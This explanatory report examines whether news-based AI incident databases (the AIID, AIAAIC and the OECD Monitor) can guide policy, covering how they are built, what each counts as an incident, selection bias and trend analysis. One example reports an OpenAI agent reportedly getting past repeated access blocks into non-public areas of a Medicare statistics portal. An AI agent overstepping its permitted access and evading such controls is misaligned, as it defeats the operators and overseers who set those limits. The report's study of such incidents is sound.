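# Are news-based AI incident databases reliable enough to guide policy?

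## How the three databases are built and what each counts as an incident

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harms someone or comes close to it. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a lawyer filing a brief that cites court cases a chatbot made up, and a tax office's software helping to brand innocent families as fraudsters. Few laws require companies to report such events, those laws are narrow, and the reports need not be made public. The public record comes mainly from three databases that draw on news reports: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

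Governments, researchers and campaigners cite all three databases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) call news-sourced databases the primary record of AI harm, but warn that they capture only a fraction of it. Whether that record is reliable enough to guide policy depends first on what a single entry represents, and then on how people use it. The three databases differ in what they count as an entry more than their similar names suggest.

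They also began for different reasons. The AIAAIC repository, the oldest, started in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue page, and has since become an open resource independent of government and industry. The AIID, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs, followed in 2020. Its founders followed the example of computer security, where a shared public list of software vulnerabilities helps engineers avoid repeating known mistakes. The OECD built its Monitor later, to track incidents in real time and supply evidence for policy.

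### One story, three routes

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) was researching public spending on medicines. It reportedly got past repeated access blocks and into non-public areas of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

A story like this reaches the AIID only if someone submits it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions up to spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of the contributors who corresponded with the database submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, though some also use keyword alerts and searches. The submitter fills in a form with the article's address, title, author, date and full text, and marks it as describing either an incident or an "issue", the database's word for a risk that has not yet turned into an event.

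A human editor then takes over. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to check that there is a specific event, that someone suffered harm or nearly did, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editor also searches for an existing record of the same event, which greatly affects the count because the AIID keeps reports and incidents separate. A report is a source document, while an incident is the editors' own short account of an event and can have any number of reports attached. A second newspaper article, a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry normally becomes another report under the existing incident number.

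Through this process, the Medicare story became Incident 1707 in the AI Incident Database. The database's *Government of Australia* page shows one record, dated 18 June 2026, with six reports attached. In the title, the agent "reportedly" gained access, which follows the house style for anything a court or regulator has not established.

The AIAAIC repository also depends on people. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes it as manually curated from public sources, with entries coded by risk, harm, sector, system and governance. Anyone may submit a case, and someone reviews it before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds this process similar to the AIID's. AIAAIC accepts a wider range of cases, though. A public row over how the Australian government handled the intrusion could qualify as a controversy in its own right,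 even if the intrusion had done no damage.

The route into the OECD Monitor has no human editor in it, at least none that the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* mentions. It goes like this:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking platform, takes in more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The Monitor retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
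2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads the summaries of the rest and sorts them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news.
3. The same two models go through the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If the event began as an incident but two of its three articles look like hazards, it becomes a hazard.
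4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in the type of harm, the severity, the country and so on, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software compares the new summary with those already in the Monitor and picks out the ten closest. The o3-mini model then decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, a new entry appears.

The Medicare story also went through this process. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists it under 20 November 2026, the date of the news about the government review and its recommendations. The summary dates the intrusion itself to June, five months earlier.

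The Monitor's pipeline runs daily on events from one to four days earlier, and it keeps adding new articles to each event for four days. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of media coverage, and it acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Step five can still add a late article to the right entry, but the match can easily fail because a summary about a government review in November may not look much like a summary about a break-in.

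If a fatal crash makes the news when it happens, when the family sues, when a regulator reports, and at the verdict, an AIID editor following the guide would record one incident with at least four reports. The Monitor could record four entries. Mengesha and colleagues think this probably does affect the Monitor's counts, since articles about an incident often appear months or even years afterwards. They also find that the filters let through "composite narratives", trend pieces that discuss many cases without describing any single event.

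The AIID has the opposite problem, but it is milder. When newspapers cover several related events as one story, its editors sometimes record them under one incident number.

### How big they are, and how fast they grow

In spring 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or 14,530 entries in all. Both have grown since. The Monitor's total stood at about 19,438 when its newest entry bore the date 27 November 2026, according to the OECD. On the AIID's side, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incident numbers between the start of May and the end of July, and the Medicare case shows that the numbering has since passed 1,700. (The numbers run slightly ahead of the true count, because editors retire a number when they find that two records describe the same event.)

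On 5 May 2024, the AIAAIC repository held 905 incidents and the AIID held 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The same paper cites an AIAAIC entry numbered 1449, so the repository's serial numbers are a poor guide to how many incidents it holds.

The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for how many entries the Monitor adds each day: about 10 in a summary table and 30 in a note beneath it. The live totals show that the higher figure is close. By the OECD's count, the listing had about 18,873 entries when the newest was from 7 November, and it gained about 565 in the 20 days to 27 November, or 28 a day. The lower figure is presumably left over from an earlier version of the page. The page may be out of date in other ways too, because it describes three labels, while the explanations that now accompany entries also mention a category called "complementary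 information".

The Monitor adds about 28 entries a day, and the AIID added about 1.6 a day over the summer, though the two probably draw on much the same news. Hazards account for part of the gap, but even without them the Monitor held more than six times as many incidents as the AIID in the spring. Some of the rest must come from trend pieces and stories split into several entries, and some from limits on what volunteers submit and editors can process. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much harm the AIID overlooks.

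### Four definitions

According to Atherton and McGregor, the AIID defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. A credible accusation is therefore enough, and an event can count even if nobody was hurt.

The OECD requires actual harm. Its definition covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

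- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event is an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to the same harms but has not. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address, so governments that adopt these definitions may still count different things.

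AIAAIC has the loosest scope of the three. It describes its repository, on the front sheet, as covering incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to" AI, algorithms and automation. That description doesn't require harm, and it includes ordinary algorithms as well as AI. This makes sense for a project that began with reputational risk, since a scandal can damage a company even without an identifiable victim.

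The European Union's AI Act has the narrowest definition of the four, because it triggers a legal duty to report. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives the Act's definition of a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. This list is close to the OECD's, but it adds "serious" to most of the harms and omits "communities". Mengesha and colleagues complain that the definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

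The AIID and the OECD also use different terms for risks and events that have not caused harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the AIID's "issue" category after a backlog built up of submissions that described risks but no events. One submission reported that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. The AIID's editors have said they plan to align issues with the OECD's "hazards", but the two categories do not fully match, because the AIID counts a near miss as an incident and the OECD counts it as a hazard. Anyone merging the datasets has to reclassify near misses by hand, or the incident totals will not be comparable.

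A language model can also apply the phrase "could plausibly lead to harm" very broadly. Of 17 entries at the top of the Monitor's listing on 21 November 2026, nine were incidents and eight were hazards. One hazard was a dispute between SpaceX and its creditors, who worried that they could not recover AI chips pledged as collateral once the company had launched them into orbit. The model classified this as a hazard on the grounds that it might indirectly cause financial harm. The AIID would almost certainly reject the story, because its rules exclude cases where AI is merely adjacent to the events.

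### Three hard cases

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in 2025 to find those that were hardest to handle under the editing rules. Three of their examples show how much an incident count can change even when the facts stay the same.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process and when the harm ended, if it has. The AIID files the whole affair as Incident 101. One could also count the harm to each family as an incident, which would give thousands, and the editors acknowledge this tension without claiming to have resolved it. The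 OECD's phrase "series of events" permits a single entry. The EU definition could support one incident or many, depending on whether one counts the malfunctioning system or each breach of someone's rights.

Recording the scandal as one incident makes sense for readers who want to learn what happened, but it is close to useless for measuring how much harm algorithms do, because the scandal then counts the same as a single embarrassing deepfake.

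Paeth and colleagues note that even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people when a product has millions of users. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) can record repeated errors as "variants" of the first incident, meaning separate events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. A wrong answer must have consequences to count, so Atherton and McGregor would normally treat one that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error. An invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it with a court, but usually not if a colleague catches it in the draft. The AIID's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page describes one error that qualified, in which a note-taking tool put a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use into an Australian patient's medical record.

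The same events can produce different numbers of incidents, depending on which published definition is used. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same wrong dose for a medicine. Fifty take it and feel ill, two of them seriously, and three of the fifty tell a newspaper. Under the OECD's definition, there are 50 incidents, or one series, and the other 950 answers are hazards. The AIID would hold three incidents, or one with two variants. Under the health criterion in the EU's definition, there are two serious incidents.

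Uber's self-driving test cars ran red lights without hitting anyone, which the AIID lists as Incident 8. It qualifies as near harm because only circumstances outside the system prevented a collision. Under the AIID's current guide, the event would usually not count if the car had noticed its own mistake and stopped, because a built-in safeguard would have worked. The OECD classes the same event as a hazard, and AIAAIC could list it as a controversy. It is not a serious incident under the EU AI Act, since no harm followed.

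| Case | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD definition | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits scandal | 1 incident | 1 controversy | 1 series, or thousands of incidents | 1, or thousands |
| Wrong dose from a chatbot (invented figures) | 3 incidents, or 1 with 2 variants | 1 controversy, or 3 incidents | 50 incidents, or 1 series; 950 hazards | 2 |
| Red light, nobody hurt | 1 incident | 1 controversy, if people object | 0 incidents, 1 hazard | 0 |

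The AIAAIC and EU columns, and most of the OECD column, show how each body's wording applies to the case, not what the body decided. The Monitor's own counts would also differ because they follow bursts of news coverage.

Counting potential harm as well as actual harm can change a total substantially in real data too. In their registry of failures and security weaknesses involving AI agents, Kumar and colleagues marked 184 of 487 records as involving a real consequence for someone. The remaining 62 per cent were mostly demonstrations by researchers and vulnerabilities disclosed before they caused any harm.

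Definitions also change within a single database. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the AIID takes a broad view of harm to society at large and indexes it as incidents. Their example is a report that YouTube's recommendations pushed election-fraud content towards the users most sceptical of the result. The October 2026 guide looks stricter, because a source that offers only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, should be recorded as an issue rather than an incident. The guide's rules are defaults that editors may depart from, and old records are not automatically updated when the rules change. A researcher who compares incidents from 2022 and 2026 may therefore be relying on two slightly different definitions.

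### What the keepers disclaim

Neither the AIID nor the OECD guarantees that its entries are true. Atherton and McGregor begin their guide by stating that the AIID records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and does not independently determine the truth of every factual claim. An incident title is an editor's summary of what the sources support and does not establish legal liability or technical cause. Editors may reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

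The OECD goes further, warning of errors and omissions in the Monitor and asking people not to present its contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. It does not verify the accuracy, completeness or validity of the articles. For example, one entry from November 2026 describes more than 30 AI agents breaking into an unnamed company and deploying ransomware within 14 minutes, based on a single security expert's account. The model labelled this an incident because the account was detailed and the expert credible, even though, according to its explanation, nobody had independently verified the attack. A policymaker who wants to use that entry should read and cite the underlying articles, as the AIID's editors also ask researchers to do.

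## Which harms reach the databases and which do not

Even if every entry in the three databases were true, the databases could still give a misleading picture of AI harms, because some kinds of harm are almost certainly far more likely than others to be recorded. This is called selection bias. If every harm had the same chance of being recorded, the databases would be a fair sample even if they missed most harms.

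### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a database as a funnel with six filters, and an event has to pass all of them:

1. Detection: someone is able to notice the harm.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
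6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The chances multiply, so modest differences at each step produce enormous differences in what gets recorded. To use invented figures, a harm that passes each of six filters 90 per cent of the time reaches the database about 53 per cent of the time, whereas one that passes each filter 30 per cent of the time reaches it about 0.07 per cent of the time, or once in roughly 1,400 cases. An analyst who found ten incidents of each kind might call them equally common, when about 19 of the first kind had happened and nearly 14,000 of the second. A single filter can cause most of this undercounting. If a harm passes five filters 90 per cent of the time and the sixth 1 per cent of the time, only 0.6 per cent of cases are recorded.

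In Mengesha and colleagues' example of a harm that easily reaches the databases, an American chatbot produces something shocking. The user sees it at once, knows that a chatbot wrote it and can take a screenshot. The screenshot goes viral, the company issues a statement, and the newspapers that AIID volunteers already read report it.

In a country where English is not the main language, a credit-scoring model could penalise people who live in certain postcodes without the harm reaching the databases. Each applicant sees only their own refusal and may not know that software was involved. The lender has the figures but no reason to publish them. If nobody affected can afford to sue and no journalist investigates, the lender may eventually replace the system without anyone having identified the problem. Even if a researcher found the pattern in lending statistics, the AIID would probably file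 it as an "issue" rather than an incident, because there is no identifiable event.

Other harms fall in between because somebody has documented them but they don't easily become public. Examples include discrimination cases that move slowly through the courts and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet.

Chatbot conversations about suicide suggest how low the recording probability can be. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025. They found only three individual cases in the OECD Monitor for the same year, after removing duplicates and trend pieces. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The two numbers also don't measure quite the same thing, since most of those conversations presumably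 ended without an injury. But the comparison suggests that a private conversation seldom enters the record unless someone is hurt or dies.

### What researchers have counted

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on a small group of contributors, and this is the easiest of its biases to measure. Its leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 of its 5,866 submissions (57 per cent) and with 902 new incidents. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, he had contributed 149 incidents as of May 2024, and he and three other named people accounted for about half of the incidents then in the database.

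*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found the same pattern in 962 AIID incidents and their 4,743 reports. Most submitters had sent one report, a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. About a third of the incidents in which a government body used a known developer's system involved the police, and seven concerned ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect this focus may partly reflect the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. One prolific submitter told them the search for more articles on an incident stops when new ones add nothing interesting or time runs out.

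An editor who searches deliberately, sometimes with machine translation, may well find more obscure and foreign cases than a hundred volunteers who send in what they happen to read. But if a database relies on a few editors, the chance that an incident is recorded depends on their time and judgement. When the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributed the drop to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

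The human editors also miss many incidents that did make the news. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled all three databases, removed Monitor entries that involved no actual harm or no AI contribution, and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 came from the Monitor and matched nothing in the other two, so the AIID and AIAAIC together held only about a third of the total. This is a better comparison than the raw totals, which include hazards and repeated stories. Any missed duplicates would exaggerate the gap, but probably not enough to explain it. The comparison can't show how many harms no newspaper reported, because all three databases would miss them.

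Large American companies appear very often in the databases. Richards and colleagues found that a company on their list of big technology firms was a developer or deployer in 35 per cent of AIID incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* lists Tesla and Facebook as deployers in 6 per cent of incidents each, and Google in 4 per cent.

The figure from Allmendinger and colleagues looks much more lopsided, but it covers only companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They compared incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors in those filings, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76 per cent of the 1,901 incidents they could match. This excludes OpenAI, which doesn't file with the Commission and was linked to more incidents than any filer except Alphabet. The five companies' matched incidents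 make up about 16 per cent of all 9,001 incidents.

The best figures by country come from the AIAAIC repository as of May 2024. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* puts the United States' share at 46.9 per cent, the United Kingdom's at 6.5, China's at 5.9 and India's at 2.3. The AIID had no country field, so the study instead cites the many American companies in the database and the outlets it draws on most, led by The Guardian with 143 reports, followed by The Verge and the New York Times.

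### What they assume

The United States' 46.9 per cent share does not by itself show bias, because nobody knows what proportion of the world's AI harm happens there. Many of these systems came into use early and on a large scale in America, so a perfect count might also put it first. India's 2.3 per cent looks implausibly low for a country with more than a sixth of the world's people, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Frequent appearances by Google and Facebook do not by themselves show bias either, since companies with billions of users would be expected to appear often.

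Several papers mention a bias toward English-language sources, but the evidence for it is thin. Richards and colleagues write that the AIID's reports come "almost exclusively" from English-language media, but they list this as a limitation and give no count. Mengesha and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that news-based databases favour events reported in English. Allmendinger and colleagues list the over-representation of large, English-speaking organisations as a limitation of their own study, also without measuring it. The bias is very likely real, and the list of most-used outlets supports it, but it remains unknown how strong it is and whether it is equally strong in all three databases.

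Claims about which types of harm go missing rest partly on counts and partly on reasoning. A database built from news can hold only what journalists cover, so one way to look for gaps is to examine news coverage itself. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to identify and label the negative effects described in articles about AI from outlets in 27 countries. Of the 16,312 articles that described at least one such effect, 50.6 per cent mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent. An article could count in more than one category. In every region, societal risks were the most common and legal and rights-related risks the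 second most common.

So a database that relies on news will probably have few environmental entries, whatever AI does to the environment. The study supports few other conclusions about the databases, though, because it covers predictions and opinion as well as events. All its articles were in English, so it can't be used to test the effect of language. The researchers also couldn't retrieve the text of about three quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls.

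*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving minors, with 1,143 from the OECD Monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. A third (447) involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation, while 79 involved addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of what harms children most. Fake nude images circulating in a school anger parents, make the news and may lead to a police investigation, whereas a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot gives reporters no specific event to cover. Every case also came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or other third party, and none contains the child's own account.

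Their warning rests on assumptions about how reporting works, because they had no outside count of dependent children to compare with. They also did not code countries, so their remark that children in less-reported regions are probably under-represented is an assumption too.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, also finds that harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in these databases. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC specifies a "sudden" one. Gradual harms, such as the loss of human creativity or AI's contribution to global warming, don't fit that definition.

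This is more than a guess, because it follows from the databases' own rules, but some slow harms are still recorded. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal went on for years and became Incident 101. A slow harm can get in once a court case, an official inquiry or a newspaper investigation turns it into news. The harms most at risk of being left out are slow ones whose victims can't bring about any of these, like the people in the penalised postcodes.

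### The critics and the keepers

The best-known criticism of the databases' coverage comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) reviewed the AIID and AIAAIC and called reporting by members of the public "invaluable, but insufficient". They argued that voluntary reporting cannot guarantee a complete record, and that researchers struggle to compare or combine the two databases' records because the databases define harm differently and collect different details. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* supports the second point, finding that the databases share only six data fields, including title, date, developer and deployer.

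The complaint about comparison has weakened somewhat since 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to recode incidents from all three databases under one scheme, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100. Jiao and colleagues did similar recoding by hand. Incompatible categories are therefore no longer much of an obstacle to anyone willing to do the work. The complaint about gaps still holds, and recoding can't supply facts that the original articles left out.

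Some of the people who criticize news-based databases also help run the AIID. Heather Frase, who co-wrote the CSET brief, is a voting member of the AIID's board. CSET supplied one of the AIID's classification schemes, its staff have collected incidents for the database, and its director of strategy, Helen Toner, is an emeritus board member. Sean McGregor, who launched the AIID and is its executive director, concedes with Mengesha and other co-authors that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms. The concession is more credible because it comes from people with reason to defend the project. But the overlap also makes the criticism less independent than it looks, so the separate findings from Richards and colleagues at Cambridge are useful.

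The keepers mainly respond that they never aimed for completeness. The AI Incident Database's About page gives its purpose as helping researchers and developers "mitigate or avoid repeated bad outcomes". One well-documented case may be enough for that, because an engineer can learn from a report of a car hitting a parked fire truck without knowing how often such crashes happen. This is a good answer to the criticism that the AIID isn't a census, but it doesn't address the missing credit-scoring model, because developers can't learn from a failure that was never recorded. Richards and colleagues also doubt that the database serves this purpose very well, since news stories rarely contain the technical detail developers need.

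Judging by its selection rules, AIAAIC doesn't aim to be complete either. According to Dixon and Frase, its editors weigh each report's relevance, impact, credibility and volume, and exclude whole subjects, including geopolitics, legislation and artificial general intelligence. Selecting reports this way is reasonable for a repository of controversies, but if "volume" means the amount of coverage, that criterion favours stories that are already widely covered.

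Another reply is that some uncertainty is unavoidable. The AIID's editors acknowledge that they record allegations, and Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology the idea of drawing "sensible conclusions from imperfect data". That is fair for individual entries, since a doubtful story can carry a warning, but selection bias is a different problem. Random errors tend to cancel out as a collection grows, whereas adding ten thousand articles from the same newspapers would still leave out the same people.

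Finally, the people who run the databases attribute some of the gaps to companies. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a US government workshop, argued that product liability makes data on accidents and malfunctions "politically challenging" to collect. Companies need to catalogue their failures to build better products, but the same catalogue could help someone sue them.

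Companies volunteer little information about incidents. The AIID's editors have tried since 2023 to tag official company responses to incidents. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports with that tag and found that only five were proactive statements from the company responsible. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, of the 1,901 matched incidents, companies had reported only 33 in their filings. Fear of lawsuits may be only part of the reason, since a single bad answer from Google's AI is too small to matter to most of Alphabet's investors.

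Liability explains why companies disclose so little. News-based databases can still record an undisclosed incident when there is public evidence, such as a wrecked vehicle or a screenshot posted online, but they cannot when the only evidence is on the company's own servers.

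## What a rising count of incidents can and cannot show

The chance that a given kind of harm reaches the databases can change from year to year. This matters because people often use the databases to show that something is getting worse.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the Monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rise, some fluctuate, and some fall. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 entries one year and 30 of 300 a few years later, its share has dropped from 20% to 10% even though it has 10 more entries.

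According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the Monitor added about 330 incidents a month in 2025. By November 2026 it was adding roughly 850 entries a month, but that figure includes hazards, which the earlier one may not.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, republishes yearly totals from the AIID. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) then charts the AI Index's copy. Because all three use the same data, finding the same rise in each does not corroborate it. Journalists also use the counts, as when TIME reported in early 2026 that cases of malicious actors using AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022.

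Around the same time, a post on the AIID's blog stated that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the "study" was an informal blog post, and see its elevation to a study as a sign of how much the public wants such judgements. In a later roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledged that it takes in many reports of deepfake scams because the news covers them heavily. Deepfake fraud may well be happening on an industrial scale, but a batch of news stories can't establish that.

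Campaigners have a reason to want a rising incident count. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people in civil society groups and concluded that evidence of increasing harm would make advocacy much more persuasive to decision-makers.

### One count, three causes

Three things determine how many entries a database gains:

**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there is, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the recording probability is the chance that a harm ends up in the database.

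Suppose people use a system a million times in a year and it causes 10 harms per 100,000 uses, or 100 in total. If the database records 2 per cent of them, it gains two entries. The next year, people use the system three million times, and the developer has halved the harm rate. Journalists have also become more interested, so the database now records 4 per cent of the 150 harms, which adds six entries. The annual count has tripled, although total harms rose by only half and the risk per use fell by half.

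The incident count measures neither the total harm, which a health service would want to know when planning support for victims, nor the rate, which a regulator would want to know when deciding whether a product has become safer.

Chance also matters with numbers this small. If nothing had changed and each of the eight entries was equally likely to fall in either year, six or more would fall in the second year about one time in seven. The formula also assumes that each recorded harm produces one entry. Because the Monitor can split a story into several entries, the formula's last term is actually the average number of entries per harm.

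### A test against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where anyone can check an AIID count against official figures. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports month by month with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025.

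The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers then applied one set of rules to both series, sorting each month into one of six phases such as "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". They borrowed the idea from public health agencies, which have to judge whether an outbreak is growing before they have complete figures. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides that gain over chance by the largest possible gain. The result is (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062,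 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Much of the mismatch arises because the AIID had no self-driving incidents in 54 per cent of the months. This put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, which California never entered, so they could not match. In the remaining months the two series agreed about a third of the time, which is better but still poor.

The two records diverge most clearly for the robotaxi company Cruise. It suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But self-driving incidents in the AIID rose slightly in the six months after the suspension. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a spike in media coverage, though the rise was small enough to be chance.

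The comparison is probably unfair to the AIID. The AIID's series isn't limited to California, and it includes incidents with Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires a human to supervise. One entry is about allegations that Tesla misrepresented that system, not about a crash. Two records that differ this much in scope wouldn't have matched closely even if both were perfect. (The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, although its dates span 74.) So the test shows that the AIID's count can't stand in for California's crash figures, but it is weaker evidence about how many Californian crashes the AIID misses. Measuring that would take a crash-by-crash comparison.

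Abraham and colleagues argue that an expert can still get useful answers from the same entries. They excluded the Tesla incidents and those outside California, read the rest, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that marked a second company's arrival, and the Cruise dragging accident in October 2023. They write that two of these correspond to important breaks in the crash data.

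The researchers don't appear to have done this reading blind. They avoided company safety reports, but they had already analysed the official crash data, and they don't describe a separate panel that hadn't seen it. Knowing roughly where turning points are makes them much easier to find. The dates also match only loosely, since the nearest breaks in the official series came six months earlier, in December 2021, and two months earlier, in August 2023.

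The reading also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of crashes depends on mileage. An expert who assumes this can use crash counts to notice when a fleet arrives or leaves, but not to discover that the cars have become less safe. Abraham and colleagues concede that they found changes in deployment rather than in risk.

Sean McGregor, the AIID's founder, co-wrote both this study and the one by Mengesha and colleagues. The weak correlation does not make his database look good, but the claim that experts can make the data usable is more favorable to it, so people with no stake in the result need to test that claim.

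### Deepfakes, where nobody knows the exposure

No authority counts how often people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the stars (public bookmarks) that users gave eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved each star's weight every two years and also adjusted for the number of Google searches for "deepfake". Across 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, the adjusted risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. They call this phase "endemic and unmitigated".

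The jump remains after changes to several of the model's settings, but every version relies on GitHub stars, which are a poor guide to how many people use commercial apps. Between February and September 2025, after the jump, the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period studied. Yet when the researchers divided the timeline more finely, the adjusted risk for those months was close to its long-run average, because the exposure index had grown so fast. They leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the index had just grown faster than the incident count.

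The six-phase rules labelled the whole period from March 2022 "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues overrode them and chose "unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that any intervention had permanently reduced the risk.

Mengesha and colleagues studied deepfake investment scams. The AIID held 13 incidents of this kind for 2024 and 21 for 2025, and complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. But nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. The researchers think attempts probably grew faster than successes, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the scams, but they don't trust their figures enough to be confident.

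### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues made more progress on chatbots and self-harm because they could use company figures and web-traffic data to estimate exposure, the number of conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The table compares the 2024 figures with their estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 and the three cases that remained after they cleaned the Monitor's matches.

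| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the Monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Distinct individual cases among them | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share (harm rate) | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

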